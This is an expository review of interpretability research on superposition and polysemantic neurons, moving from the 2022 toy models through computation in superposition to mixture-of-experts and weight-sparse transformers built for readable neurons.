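Research on the model has continued into 2026. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes three regimes for equally important features: no superposition; partial representation, in which some features share dimensions and the network drops others; and full representation, in which the network stores every feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) studies which W and b reproduce every sufficiently sparse input well, rather than which minimize the average error. It also notes that the W learned in the 2022 experiments sometimes resembles an equiangular tight frame, a set of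 evenly spread vectors whose lines all meet at the same angle. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) replaces the ReLU and the bias with an odd power, such as the cube, which leaves a signal of 1 unchanged but reduces a false signal of 0.1 to 0.001.

The 2026 review also describes a different toy model, quadratic in its inputs, for which one can calculate when sharing helps. This depends on the ratio of a feature's fourth moment (the average of x⁴) to the square of its second moment (the average of x²). For the data of the 2022 paper, without subtracting the mean, the ratio is 9/(5p), so it rises as features become sparser. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions against applying the threshold to other models without checking which moment and which loss are relevant.

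### From the toy model to language models

Nobody knows what the true features of a language model are, so one can't check their lengths and angles. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) identifies this as the obstacle to measuring superposition outside toy models. An indirect test is to derive a prediction from the toy model that can be checked without a list of features.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used the toy model to study scaling laws, the regular decline of a language model's loss as the model grows. They kept the ReLU output model but made some features more frequent than others. They also changed the training rule to set the amount of superposition directly. One setting pulls all the feature vectors toward zero, so the model represents only the frequent features, while the opposite setting pushes them all toward length 1.

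With weak superposition, the loss came almost entirely from features the network had dropped, so how fast it fell as the number of dimensions m grew depended on how often each feature occurred in the data. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the loss should fall roughly as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.5, doubling m lowers the loss by about 29%.

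With strong superposition, the network stored all the features, and the loss came from their overlaps. When many vectors share m dimensions as evenly as possible, the cosine between two of them is about 1/√m in absolute value. The squared error that one feature causes on another is then about 1/m, so doubling m halves the loss. In the experiments, this scaling held for a wide range of feature frequency distributions. The loss declined faster only when frequencies fell off very steeply.

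Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models show strong superposition and that the loss falls approximately as 1/m in them too. This is the most direct quantitative link so far between the toy model and real language models, but it has weaknesses. Part of the evidence for strong superposition is just that these models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, and tokens may not be features in the sense of the 2022 paper. Larger models also usually have more layers, so their loss may fall for reasons unrelated to overlaps. In their toy model, Liu and colleagues imposed strong superposition through the training rule, while in 2022 it emerged from sparsity alone. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues for the claim that production models are in the strong regime and builds a theory of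 training on that claim, so it isn't independent confirmation.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that features are independent. In most of the 2022 experiments, interference is noise, which the network reduces by spreading features apart and then removes with the ReLU. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that this picture doesn't explain the structure of real language models, where related features form clusters and some lie on circles. If two features usually occur together, the signal one produces along the other's direction is usually correct, so an overlap between them can help to reconstruct both. In toy models with correlated data, these overlaps produced clusters and circles like those in language models. Elhage and colleagues had seen a small case of this in their hexagon, where correlated features lay side by side, but they had treated it as a second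 choice for when there wasn't room to put the features at right angles.

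## Toy models with neurons: alignment, mixing and computation

A toy model with a ReLU only at its output can show how many features fit into a hidden layer, but not whether they align with neurons. The output depends on the weight matrix W only through WᵀW. For any rotation O, replacing W by OW gives (OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW, so the output stays the same for every input. Any count of polysemantic neurons would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

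To give the hidden layer a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues considered adding either an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations) or an activation function. They chose the activation function because the layers they most wanted to understand, the MLP layers of transformers, have one.

### A ReLU in the hidden layer

The new model applies a ReLU twice:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

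Elhage and colleagues trained the model on the same kind of data as before, with five neurons and ten features, each 25% less important than the one before it. Models this small often got stuck in poor solutions, so they trained 1,000 at each sparsity level and kept the one with the lowest loss. Each entry of W now connects a feature to a particular neuron, and these connections were orderly.

| Density, 1 − S | Neurons with one feature | Features stored | What the remaining neurons do |
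|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | 5 | None remain |
| About 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 6 | Two neurons represent three features |
| 0.15 | 2 | 7 | Three neurons represent five features, in no simple pattern |
| 0.12 | 1 | 7 | One neuron separates important from unimportant features; each important one also uses two of the other three neurons, each unimportant one uses one |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 8 | As above, but important features use three of the other four neurons |
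| 0.04 and below | 0 | 10 | Each feature has its own pair of neurons |

The encoding of three features on two neurons shows how the hidden ReLU helps. The features have weights proportional to (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the ReLU, the first feature activates both neurons, the second only the left one and the third only the right one. Each neuron responds to two features, but the three activation patterns differ. At the sparsest settings, the model used all ten possible pairs of its five neurons.

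Features lined up with individual neurons when they were common and shared neurons when they were rare. At intermediate densities, a single model contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Hobbhahn's replication gave the same results.

Elhage and colleagues nevertheless had a serious objection to their own model. Copying the input doesn't require a nonlinearity in the hidden layer, so the ReLU there only restricts how the network can encode features, and the network learns ways around that restriction. Suppose a neuron's input varies between −1 and 1. A bias of 1 shifts it to between 0 and 2, where ReLU changes nothing, and the output layer can subtract the constant. The hidden layer is then linear in practice, and its axes are no longer privileged. When the researchers left out the hidden bias but used enough features, the model simulated a bias by averaging over many of them.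 They called this "a significant mark against" studying the model, and kept the model small because of it.

### Computing absolute values

They therefore gave the network a task that it can't do without the hidden ReLU, which was to output the absolute value of every feature. Two neurons are enough for one feature, because

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x = −0.7, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. The data were the same as before, except that an active feature now took a random value between −1 and 1. The network also had separate weights for input and output:

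h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

A model trained with three features and six neurons learned exactly this solution, using one neuron for the positive side of each feature and another for the negative side.

The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. Importance fell by 20% from each feature to the next, so the first 20 features accounted for about 99% of the total importance. Even so, features began to share neurons as the data became sparser. At densities of 1 and 0.3, every neuron served a single feature. At 0.1, a few were slightly polysemantic. At 0.03, a small number of neurons each served many unimportant features, and the number of such neurons grew as density fell further. At 0.001, when about 90% of inputs contained no active feature, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

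Elhage and colleagues pointed out two resemblances between the toy models and real networks. At intermediate densities, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic while others were very mixed, much as in some layers of vision models. Many neurons also had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron would seem to have a single meaning to someone who looked only at its strongest activations, the problem that undermined the SoLU ratings. Elhage and colleagues called the resemblance suggestive. The toy models show that ordinary training can produce such neurons, but not that language models have them for the same reason.

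### A neuron shared unequally

In the earlier model, two features could share a dimension by taking opposite signs, because the sign of the hidden value showed which one was active. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so two features can't share a neuron this way. Suppose a neuron with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1) is meant to handle positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂. If x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0, the neuron adds 0.4 to both outputs, though the second should be 0.

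In a model with limited sharing, Elhage and colleagues found a different arrangement, which they called asymmetric superposition. Their example has input weights of (2, −1/2) and output weights of (1/2, 2). Each feature's input and output weights still multiply to 1 in absolute value, so the feature's own signal has the right size, but the false signals are no longer equal.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Correct output | Equal sharing | Asymmetric sharing |
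|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 1.6) |
| (0, −0.4) | (0, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.4) |

For the first input, the asymmetric neuron's activation is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which adds 0.4 to the first output and 1.6 to the second. For the second input, the activation is 0.2, which adds 0.1 to the first output and 0.4 to the second. The second feature hardly disturbs the first, but the first disturbs the second four times as much as with equal sharing. By itself this would be worse, because squaring the errors gives the one large error much more weight.

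The model used another neuron to remove the large error. If this neuron responds to positive x₁ and has an output weight of −4 on the second output, it contributes −1.6 for the input (0.4, 0), which cancels the false signal. A more negative weight would also work, because the output ReLU turns a negative sum into zero. On these two inputs, only the error of 0.1 remains.

The outputs are wrong when both features are active. For the input (0.4, 0.4), the shared neuron's activation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it adds 1.2 to the second output. A third neuron, which handles the positive side of x₂, adds 0.4, and the inhibiting neuron subtracts 1.6. The second output is therefore 0 and the first is 0.3, when both should be 0.4.

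In this simplified form the trick saves no neurons, because the shared neuron and the inhibiting neuron could each handle one half without interference. It can be useful only if the weights also serve other purposes in the full network. Elhage and colleagues did not explain every weight, but they believed the unexplained ones acted as small biases that apply only in some circumstances.

### What the experiment shows about computation

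Elhage and colleagues concluded that networks can both store features and compute in superposition. They therefore suggested that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones.

The absolute-value model supports a narrower claim. Its input and output each have 100 coordinates, one for every feature, and only the 40 neurons in between are mixed. The model does not take in features that are already in superposition or output its results in superposition, as a layer inside a transformer presumably does. Each output also depends on only one input, so the network never combines two features into a third.

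The appearance of mixed neurons also doesn't show how much computation the network gains from them. Elhage and colleagues explained that they couldn't measure this by comparing losses at different sparsities, because changing the sparsity changes the task. Comparing losses at one sparsity avoids that problem. Without sharing neurons, a network could compute 20 features exactly and output the average value for each of the other 80. Each dropped feature would add a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), as in the first toy model. If the trained network has a lower total loss on the same data, it does better by sharing neurons than it would with this simple solution.

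### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, asked how a network should divide a limited number of neurons among its features. They published this work, most of it done at Redwood Research, in October 2022. They defined the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Elhage and colleagues had used this measure of dimensionality, which ranges from 0 for an ignored feature to 1 for a feature with its own dimension. Its sum over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions.

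Capacity can then be treated as a fixed budget to divide among features. At the lowest loss, moving a little capacity from one feature to another brings no improvement, so all features with a capacity strictly between 0 and 1 must benefit equally from a little more. A feature stays at 0 if it would benefit less than they do, and at 1 if taking some of its capacity away would raise the loss more than giving it to the others could lower it. Sharing dimensions makes sense when returns diminish, so that a feature benefits more from the first half of a dimension than from the second. When returns increase, it is better to give some features whole dimensions and others nothing.

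To work this out exactly, Scherlis and colleagues used neurons that square their inputs. The task was to compute the single number Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the network added up the outputs of its neurons and a bias. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the best bias, the expected loss is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where the second sum counts every pair of different features twice. Again there is a benefit from representing features and a cost from interference. The number k is the kurtosis, here the average of x⁴, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it.

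With one neuron and two features of importance 1, giving the neuron to one feature and dropping the other results in a loss of k − 1. If both features share the neuron with equal weights, the lowest possible loss is 4(k − 1)/(k + 1), which is smaller whenever k is above 3. At k = 9, the loss is 8 when one feature is dropped and 3.2 when both share the neuron, while at k = 2 the losses are 1 and 1.33.

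The same threshold holds for any number of features. When k is below 3, features never share dimensions in the best network, whatever their importances. When k is above 3, features can share dimensions if their importances differ by less than a factor of (k − 1)/2. At k = 9, for example, the most important shared feature must be less than four times as important as the least important one.

For sparse features with uniformly distributed strengths, the kurtosis k is again 9/(5p), which is above 3 when the density p is below 0.6. But a heavy-tailed feature can have a kurtosis above 3 even if it is never exactly zero. In this model, sparsity encourages sharing only because it raises the kurtosis.

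Although the squaring acts on each neuron separately, the quadratic model has no privileged basis, because the sum of the squared activations is the squared length of Wx, which a rotation doesn't change. A coordinate-wise nonlinearity therefore doesn't always make the axes special, since the next step can undo its effect. Scherlis and colleagues' exact results concern how features divide up the dimensions, as in the first toy model, and don't explain why features line up with particular neurons.

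For other activation functions, they relied on experiments. With squaring, ReLU and GeLU, their network switched abruptly between ignoring a feature and giving it a full dimension when sparsity was mild, and changed gradually when sparsity was high. In the model that reproduces its inputs, by contrast, features often stayed near a capacity of 1/2, presumably as opposed pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share its dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. The details of the phase diagrams therefore depend on both the task and the activation function.

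The task also affected the geometry. Scherlis and colleagues proved that when the features' capacities add up to the number of dimensions, the features split into blocks at right angles, with interference only inside a block. The polygons and opposed pairs of the first toy model are small blocks, whereas the quadratic model put all its shared features into one large block. If the blocks are small, one can choose axes on which each neuron mixes only a few features, but with a single large block neurons mix many features on any axes. Two networks with the same amount of superposition could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to interpret.

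### Mixed neurons by accident

All of these accounts attribute polysemantic neurons to having too few neurons for the features. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) proposed a second cause that can operate alongside the first. Networks start training with random weights, so a neuron may by chance be the best starting point for two unrelated features. Training can then strengthen both connections, even if other neurons are free.

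An early report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates this in a model similar to the first toy model, but with at least as many neurons as features, no biases, and an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Only one feature is active in each input. The process runs as follows:

1. Each feature starts with small random weights on all the neurons. The pressure to reproduce the feature increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all weights by the same amount.
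2. Large weights grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature has a single neuron left.
3. With m neurons, two given features end up on the same neuron with a probability of about 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them has to leave. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both stay.

With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, this is 64 with 256 neurons and still 4 with 4,096 neurons, or 16 neurons per feature. Experiments over this range agreed well with the formula.

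The clearest way to tell whether features share neurons because of a shortage or by accident is to add neurons. Sharing caused by a shortage should disappear once there are as many neurons as features, but accidental sharing would persist until the number of neurons approached the square of the number of features. When nobody can count a network's features, idle neurons might be a useful sign of accidental sharing, because a network short of neurons should not leave any unused. For example, if a network has 256 features and 256 neurons, and 64 of the neurons hold two features each, the other 128 features need only 128 neurons, leaving about 64 idle.

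*Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests repairing a mixed neuron by copying it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. This is less useful as a test of what caused the mixing, because the additional neuron would also help if the cause were a shortage of neurons. The report leaves open whether one can identify the cause from the finished weights alone.

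Nobody knows how often such accidents happen in real networks. A reader of the report suspected that the result depends on features never occurring together, and predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer if features did occur together. One of the researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that this needed testing. The result is also limited by its use of an L1 penalty on activations, which few networks have, though Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect. Chance probably doesn't explain the mixed neurons in the 2022 hidden-layer model, because Elhage and colleagues kept only the best of 1,000 runs and sharing neurons hurt performance when features occurred together.

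*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises the possibility that a language model neuron that seems to respond to several concepts is responding to one word with several senses. Measures of superposition that ignore this can count a neuron as mixed when its inputs just share a word.

### Computing with features already in superposition

The absolute-value model left open part of the computation claim, namely whether a layer can take in features in superposition, combine them, and pass on the results also in superposition. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) say in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that the 2022 models involve "almost no computation". This understates the computation in the absolute-value experiment, but none of the 2022 models received its inputs in superposition.

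Hänni and colleagues studied features that are either 0 or 1 and asked a network to compute the logical AND of every pair. One neuron can do this for one pair, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious solution needs as many neurons. Their construction needs far fewer:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weights of 1, and give it a bias of −1. It then responds only if at least two features in its subset are active.
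2. To find out whether A and B are both active, average the activations of all the neurons that are connected to both.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and each is connected to any given feature with probability 0.1. About 100 of them are connected to both A and B. If A and B are the only active features, all 100 output 1, so their average is 1. If A and C are active, only the 10 or so that are also connected to C respond, so the average is about 0.1. If C and D are active, about one responds, so the average is about 0.01. The answers are slightly wrong, but they can be told apart as long as few features are active at once.

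For inputs with one coordinate per feature, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log n, where n is the number of features. For inputs in superposition, one layer needs roughly √n neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors would build up in a deep network, so Hänni and colleagues placed an error-correcting layer after each computing layer, which raises the requirement to roughly n^(2/3) neurons per layer. They also used a stricter standard than the 2022 models, requiring that a linear map be able to read every result with a small error on every input. The 2022 models could apply a ReLU to each result and only had to be accurate on average.

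They also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the ANDs readable without any training. A linear probe (a linear map fitted to detect a property from a network's activations) can therefore find a feature that the network never uses, which is a reason for caution about any method that looks for features only in the activations.

Computing with features takes far more neurons than storing them, according to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024). The lower bound comes from a counting argument. Suppose a network has to compute 1,000 chosen pairs, in a given order, out of the 499,500 possible pairs. Specifying each pair takes about 19 bits, so the whole list takes about 19,000 bits. Different lists require different parameters, so the parameters must hold at least that many bits. At 8 bits each, that is about 2,400 parameters,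 or a square weight matrix for 49 neurons.

In general, a layer that computes F such outputs needs at least on the order of √(F log F) neurons, even if it is allowed some errors, so m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features. For 10,000 neurons this is around ten million, up to a constant factor. By the coin-tossing argument, 10,000 dimensions have room for at least 72 billion nearly orthogonal directions. The number of directions that fit into a layer is therefore a poor guide to how many features it can compute.

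Hänni and colleagues' most efficient result seems to beat this bound, but it keeps inputs and outputs out of superposition and doesn't count the weights that read off the results. Adler and Shavit require the inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition. They give a construction that comes close to their bound and makes no errors, so one can stack any number of these layers as long as only a few features are active at once.

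The phrase "computation in superposition" can mean either working with features that are already in superposition or computing more functions than there are neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025) separates these two problems and calls the second compressed computation. By this distinction, the absolute-value model of 2022 performs compressed computation, since its inputs and outputs are not in superposition.

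Both sets of proofs show what networks could compute with suitable weights, but not whether training produces such weights. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small trained networks. The technique routes the inputs of each output into a separate channel, and the channels are in superposition. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes to GPT-2's activations hardly affected its output. Error correction would have that effect, but they call the evidence weak. They also list assumptions that real networks may not satisfy, including that features are sparse and take only two values.

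## Training networks to have readable neurons, from late 2022

If mixed neurons let a small network do the work of a larger one, removing them should make the network less capable. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed three ways of dealing with superposition: training models without it, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or changing a model just enough to make those directions easier to find. Each aimed for a complete list of the model's features. With such a list, one might be able to show that no feature for deceptive behavior is involved in a particular computation, which examples alone can't establish.

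Finding the feature directions after training doesn't affect the model's performance. But nobody knows how many features to look for, and for a large model the data would cover millions of neurons and billions of tokens. In the toy models, an L1 penalty on the hidden activations during training easily removed superposition, but it raised the loss.

Elhage and colleagues expected language models to perform much worse without superposition, because many features are rare enough to share neurons with little interference. For example, language models store information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up less than one token in a million. A layer without sharing might need several times as many neurons to perform equally well.

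They expected that removing a little superposition would barely raise the loss, because the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum.

### Paying for neurons or for computation

The estimate of a large performance loss assumes a fixed number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that computation is the scarcer resource. An ordinary MLP layer computes every neuron for every token, including the many that turn out to be inactive.

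A neuron that responds to two unrelated features, each present in one token out of 1,000, is active on about two tokens in 1,000. Two dedicated neurons would each be active on one in 1,000, so the total would be the same. If a model were limited only by how many neurons are active on average, splitting the mixed neuron in two would remove the interference between the features without increasing that number.

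Mixture-of-experts models divide the MLP layer into blocks, called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token. A layer that uses one expert out of k has k times as many neurons as an ordinary layer for about the same computation. Neurons for German text, for example, needn't run on French text. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected these models to have less superposition. They thought it too optimistic to assume that inactive neurons need no computation, since a router can only switch off whole blocks, but they thought a competitive model without superposition was still plausible.

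### Readable neurons at no cost in a toy model

Two months later, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, reported a case in which readable neurons cost nothing. In their main task, a fixed random matrix compresses 512 features into 64 numbers x, and the network has to recover the features from them. About eight features are active at a time. The network has one hidden layer, whose size the researchers could choose freely:

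h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

The loss is the squared error between y and the true features. Most experiments used 1,024 neurons, two for every feature.

Jermyn and colleagues scored each neuron by switching on one feature at a time at full strength, then dividing the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to four scores 0.25. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

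Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, produced networks with the same loss but very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, and another five had two.

The monosemantic neurons all had negative biases, so the researchers tried to produce more of them by setting the biases in advance:

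1. Start every bias near −1, which is low enough that no neuron is active.
2. Shrink the biases slowly toward zero. Inactive neurons receive no gradient, so at first nothing else changes. Once the biases are small enough for some neurons to become active, ordinary training takes over.
3. Stop shrinking the biases halfway through training, so that the finished network minimizes the ordinary loss.

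Negative biases made the networks highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before, and worked about as well as the best L1 penalty tested. As in the earlier toy models, the biases filtered out interference. In one network, the monosemantic neurons for a feature stayed inactive until the feature's strength reached about 0.4.

Each of these networks still had 65 neurons that responded to many features, one more than the number of input dimensions. Together, these neurons computed a nearly linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to the strength of its corresponding feature. Since a feature that looks weak may still be real, the best guess for it is a little above zero.

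With more than 512 neurons, the number of features, networks that started with negative biases had a lower loss than those that started with ordinary ones. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons their loss was slightly higher, and with 16 to 128 there was no visible difference.

Training therefore produced readable neurons without raising the loss, or even while lowering it, mainly in networks with plenty of neurons. A layer with two neurons per feature doesn't need superposition, so its mixed neurons are more like the accidental ones that Lecomte et al. later described. If language models have far more features than neurons, the smaller networks are the better comparison, and most features in those networks can't have their own neuron whatever the starting bias.

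Adding neurons would solve this, but it requires more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset the increase by giving each layer a fixed, random subset of the possible connections. This raised the loss so much that a fully connected layer did better with the same amount of computation.

The method was also fragile. On a task that required absolute values, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss, but a negative starting bias reliably produced them only if the biases shrank slowly. When about 128 features were active at once, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained. Because the score tests one feature at a time, it can miss a neuron that becomes active only when several unrelated features add up.

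### Why Anthropic gave up on architecture

Jermyn and Schiefer also co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), in which Anthropic's researchers gave up on this approach for language models. They write that they had expected models without superposition to be possible and useful for research, but much worse at prediction. They even trained models in which only one neuron is active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no combination of neurons can stand for a feature, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

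Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The model outputs one set of probabilities when the neuron is on and another when it is off. The loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct token), which is cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models.

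- If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron is on, at a loss of 0. In the other three quarters of cases it has to give B, C and D a probability of 1/3 each, at a loss of ln 3. The average is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has two candidates left, each with a probability of 1/2. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

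The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss. Being right about A is worth less than narrowing down every input to two possibilities.

In this setting, the neuron lowers the loss by exactly the entropy of its on-off state, which is greatest when it is on for half of all inputs. With 1,000 equally common features, a neuron for one feature would lower the loss by about 0.008, and a neuron for 500 of them would lower it by 0.69. But with four features, if A made up half of the inputs and the other three were equally common, a neuron for A would be the best choice, with a loss of 0.55 compared to 0.61 for a neuron for both A and B. The incentive to mix features is therefore strongest when they are rare, as most features in language are thought to be.

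Bricken and colleagues add that the problem needn't arise with a squared-error loss. In the four-feature example, when the neuron responds only to A, the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer is 0 for a quarter of the inputs and 2/3 for the rest, which averages 1/2. When the neuron responds to A and B, the error is always 1/2. This may help explain why Jermyn and colleagues found readable neurons without increasing the loss, since they trained their networks on squared error.

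The example gives good reason to doubt that sparse activations alone will make every neuron in a language model monosemantic. It is weaker evidence about how far one can reduce the mixing. A real layer has thousands of neurons, and when many can be active at once, a network can use a second neuron to separate A from B instead of choosing between them. Bricken and colleagues concluded only that architectural changes can't produce fully monosemantic language models.

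They turned to finding the features after training, which is a sparse coding problem. Standard methods for it had suffered from overfitting, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is its strength. An L1 penalty keeps most of the strengths at zero. The rest of the loss is squared error, so the incentive in the four-feature example doesn't apply.

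"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) describes autoencoders trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoders extracted between 512 and 131,072 features, and the run studied most closely had 4,096, eight for each neuron. The paper found that the typical feature was interpretable and that the features had clearer meanings than the neurons did.

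### Mixture-of-experts models

Other researchers kept trying to make the neurons themselves readable, but none has produced a competitive language model in which most neurons have a single meaning. Mixture-of-experts models provide the best evidence that neurons can be made somewhat more readable without reducing performance, as Elhage and colleagues had predicted.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) tests the prediction in toy models with 100 features. Features assigned to one expert don't interfere with those assigned to another, so the mixtures had less superposition. But an ordinary model with 20 hidden dimensions had a lower loss than every mixture, at every level of sparsity. The mixtures also had 20 dimensions in total but used only four or five for each input. The 2022 argument was about models with equal computation, so this result doesn't refute it, but it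 does show that dividing a fixed number of dimensions among experts increases the loss.

Full-sized mixture-of-experts language models are now common because they take little computation to run for their quality. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared their neurons with those of ordinary models. They tested how well a simple classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and kinds of code, from a single neuron and from up to 64. One neuron was often nearly enough in mixture-of-experts models, while in ordinary models the classifier often did poorly with one neuron and improved a lot with more.

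The difference was larger for models that used a smaller share of their experts. Neurons in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, were less readable than those in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time, had more readable neurons than an ordinary model from the same family that uses all 7 billion, so total size doesn't seem to be the reason.

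These models were built for performance, so their readability was a by-product, but the test may exaggerate it. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any layer and any expert, so a model with more experts had more chances to do well. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, a narrower and possibly easier set. A neuron that reliably detects a concept may also respond to things outside the 58 concepts tested.

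Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, set out to improve the design. Their model, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside each expert, which reduced the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to about 166. Its router uses the weights to estimate which experts would have the fewest active neurons for a given token, and chooses those.

The small models in the table were trained on written records of chess games, where the position on the board shows what a model ought to represent. They all used the same number of parameters for each token. Coverage is the score of the best neuron for each property of the board, averaged over the properties, and reconstruction measures how well one can recover the position from the neurons.

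| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with GeLU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| The same with SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet-HD, a mixture designed for monosemantic experts | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Switch, a standard mixture-of-experts design | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Nearly all of the gain in coverage came from using a mixture of experts at all, since the standard design scored almost as well as MoE-X. ReLU accounted for most of the further gain in reconstruction. The mixtures had 16,384 neurons to choose from, against 4,096 in the ordinary model. The design is meant to provide more neurons, but having more also makes it easier to find a good one for each property.

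SoLU and Monet, both intended to make models more readable, scored below the ordinary transformer in a test by Yang and colleagues. They took this as a sign that the field needs to re-examine claims that a design makes models more readable. But their test covered only chess, and they had an interest in a rival design doing well.

Any loss in MoE-X's performance on ordinary text was small and inconsistent. On one widely used collection of web pages, the small version's perplexity was 6% higher than that of a standard mixture-of-experts model of the same size, and the medium version's was 4% lower. Yang and colleagues also had a language model describe 1,000 neurons and then use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. On this test, the small MoE-X scored about the same as the features that a sparse autoencoder found in GPT-2, and the medium one scored higher.

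### Removing most of the weights

Mixture-of-experts models keep nearly all their weights in use, so a neuron with a clear meaning may still connect to everything around it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the connections instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually tightening the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Training therefore determines which connections remain, whereas Jermyn and colleagues had fixed theirs at random beforehand.

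The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how readable they were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible while keeping the task loss below a target, freezing each removed part at its average activation. They then counted the connections in the circuit that remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

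The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

A stronger test used a circuit that measures how deeply brackets are nested in lists. It does this by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete model did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

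These circuits are much easier to follow than anything in the SoLU models, but a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a leading model.

Despite this tradeoff, some neurons remained polysemantic. Only some parts of the circuits had a single meaning across all the training data, and concepts in the harder tasks were often spread over several neurons that also had other functions. Gao and colleagues suggested that a little superposition may always be worthwhile, or that their models needed far more neurons. Bricken and colleagues' argument offers another explanation, since these models also train on cross-entropy.

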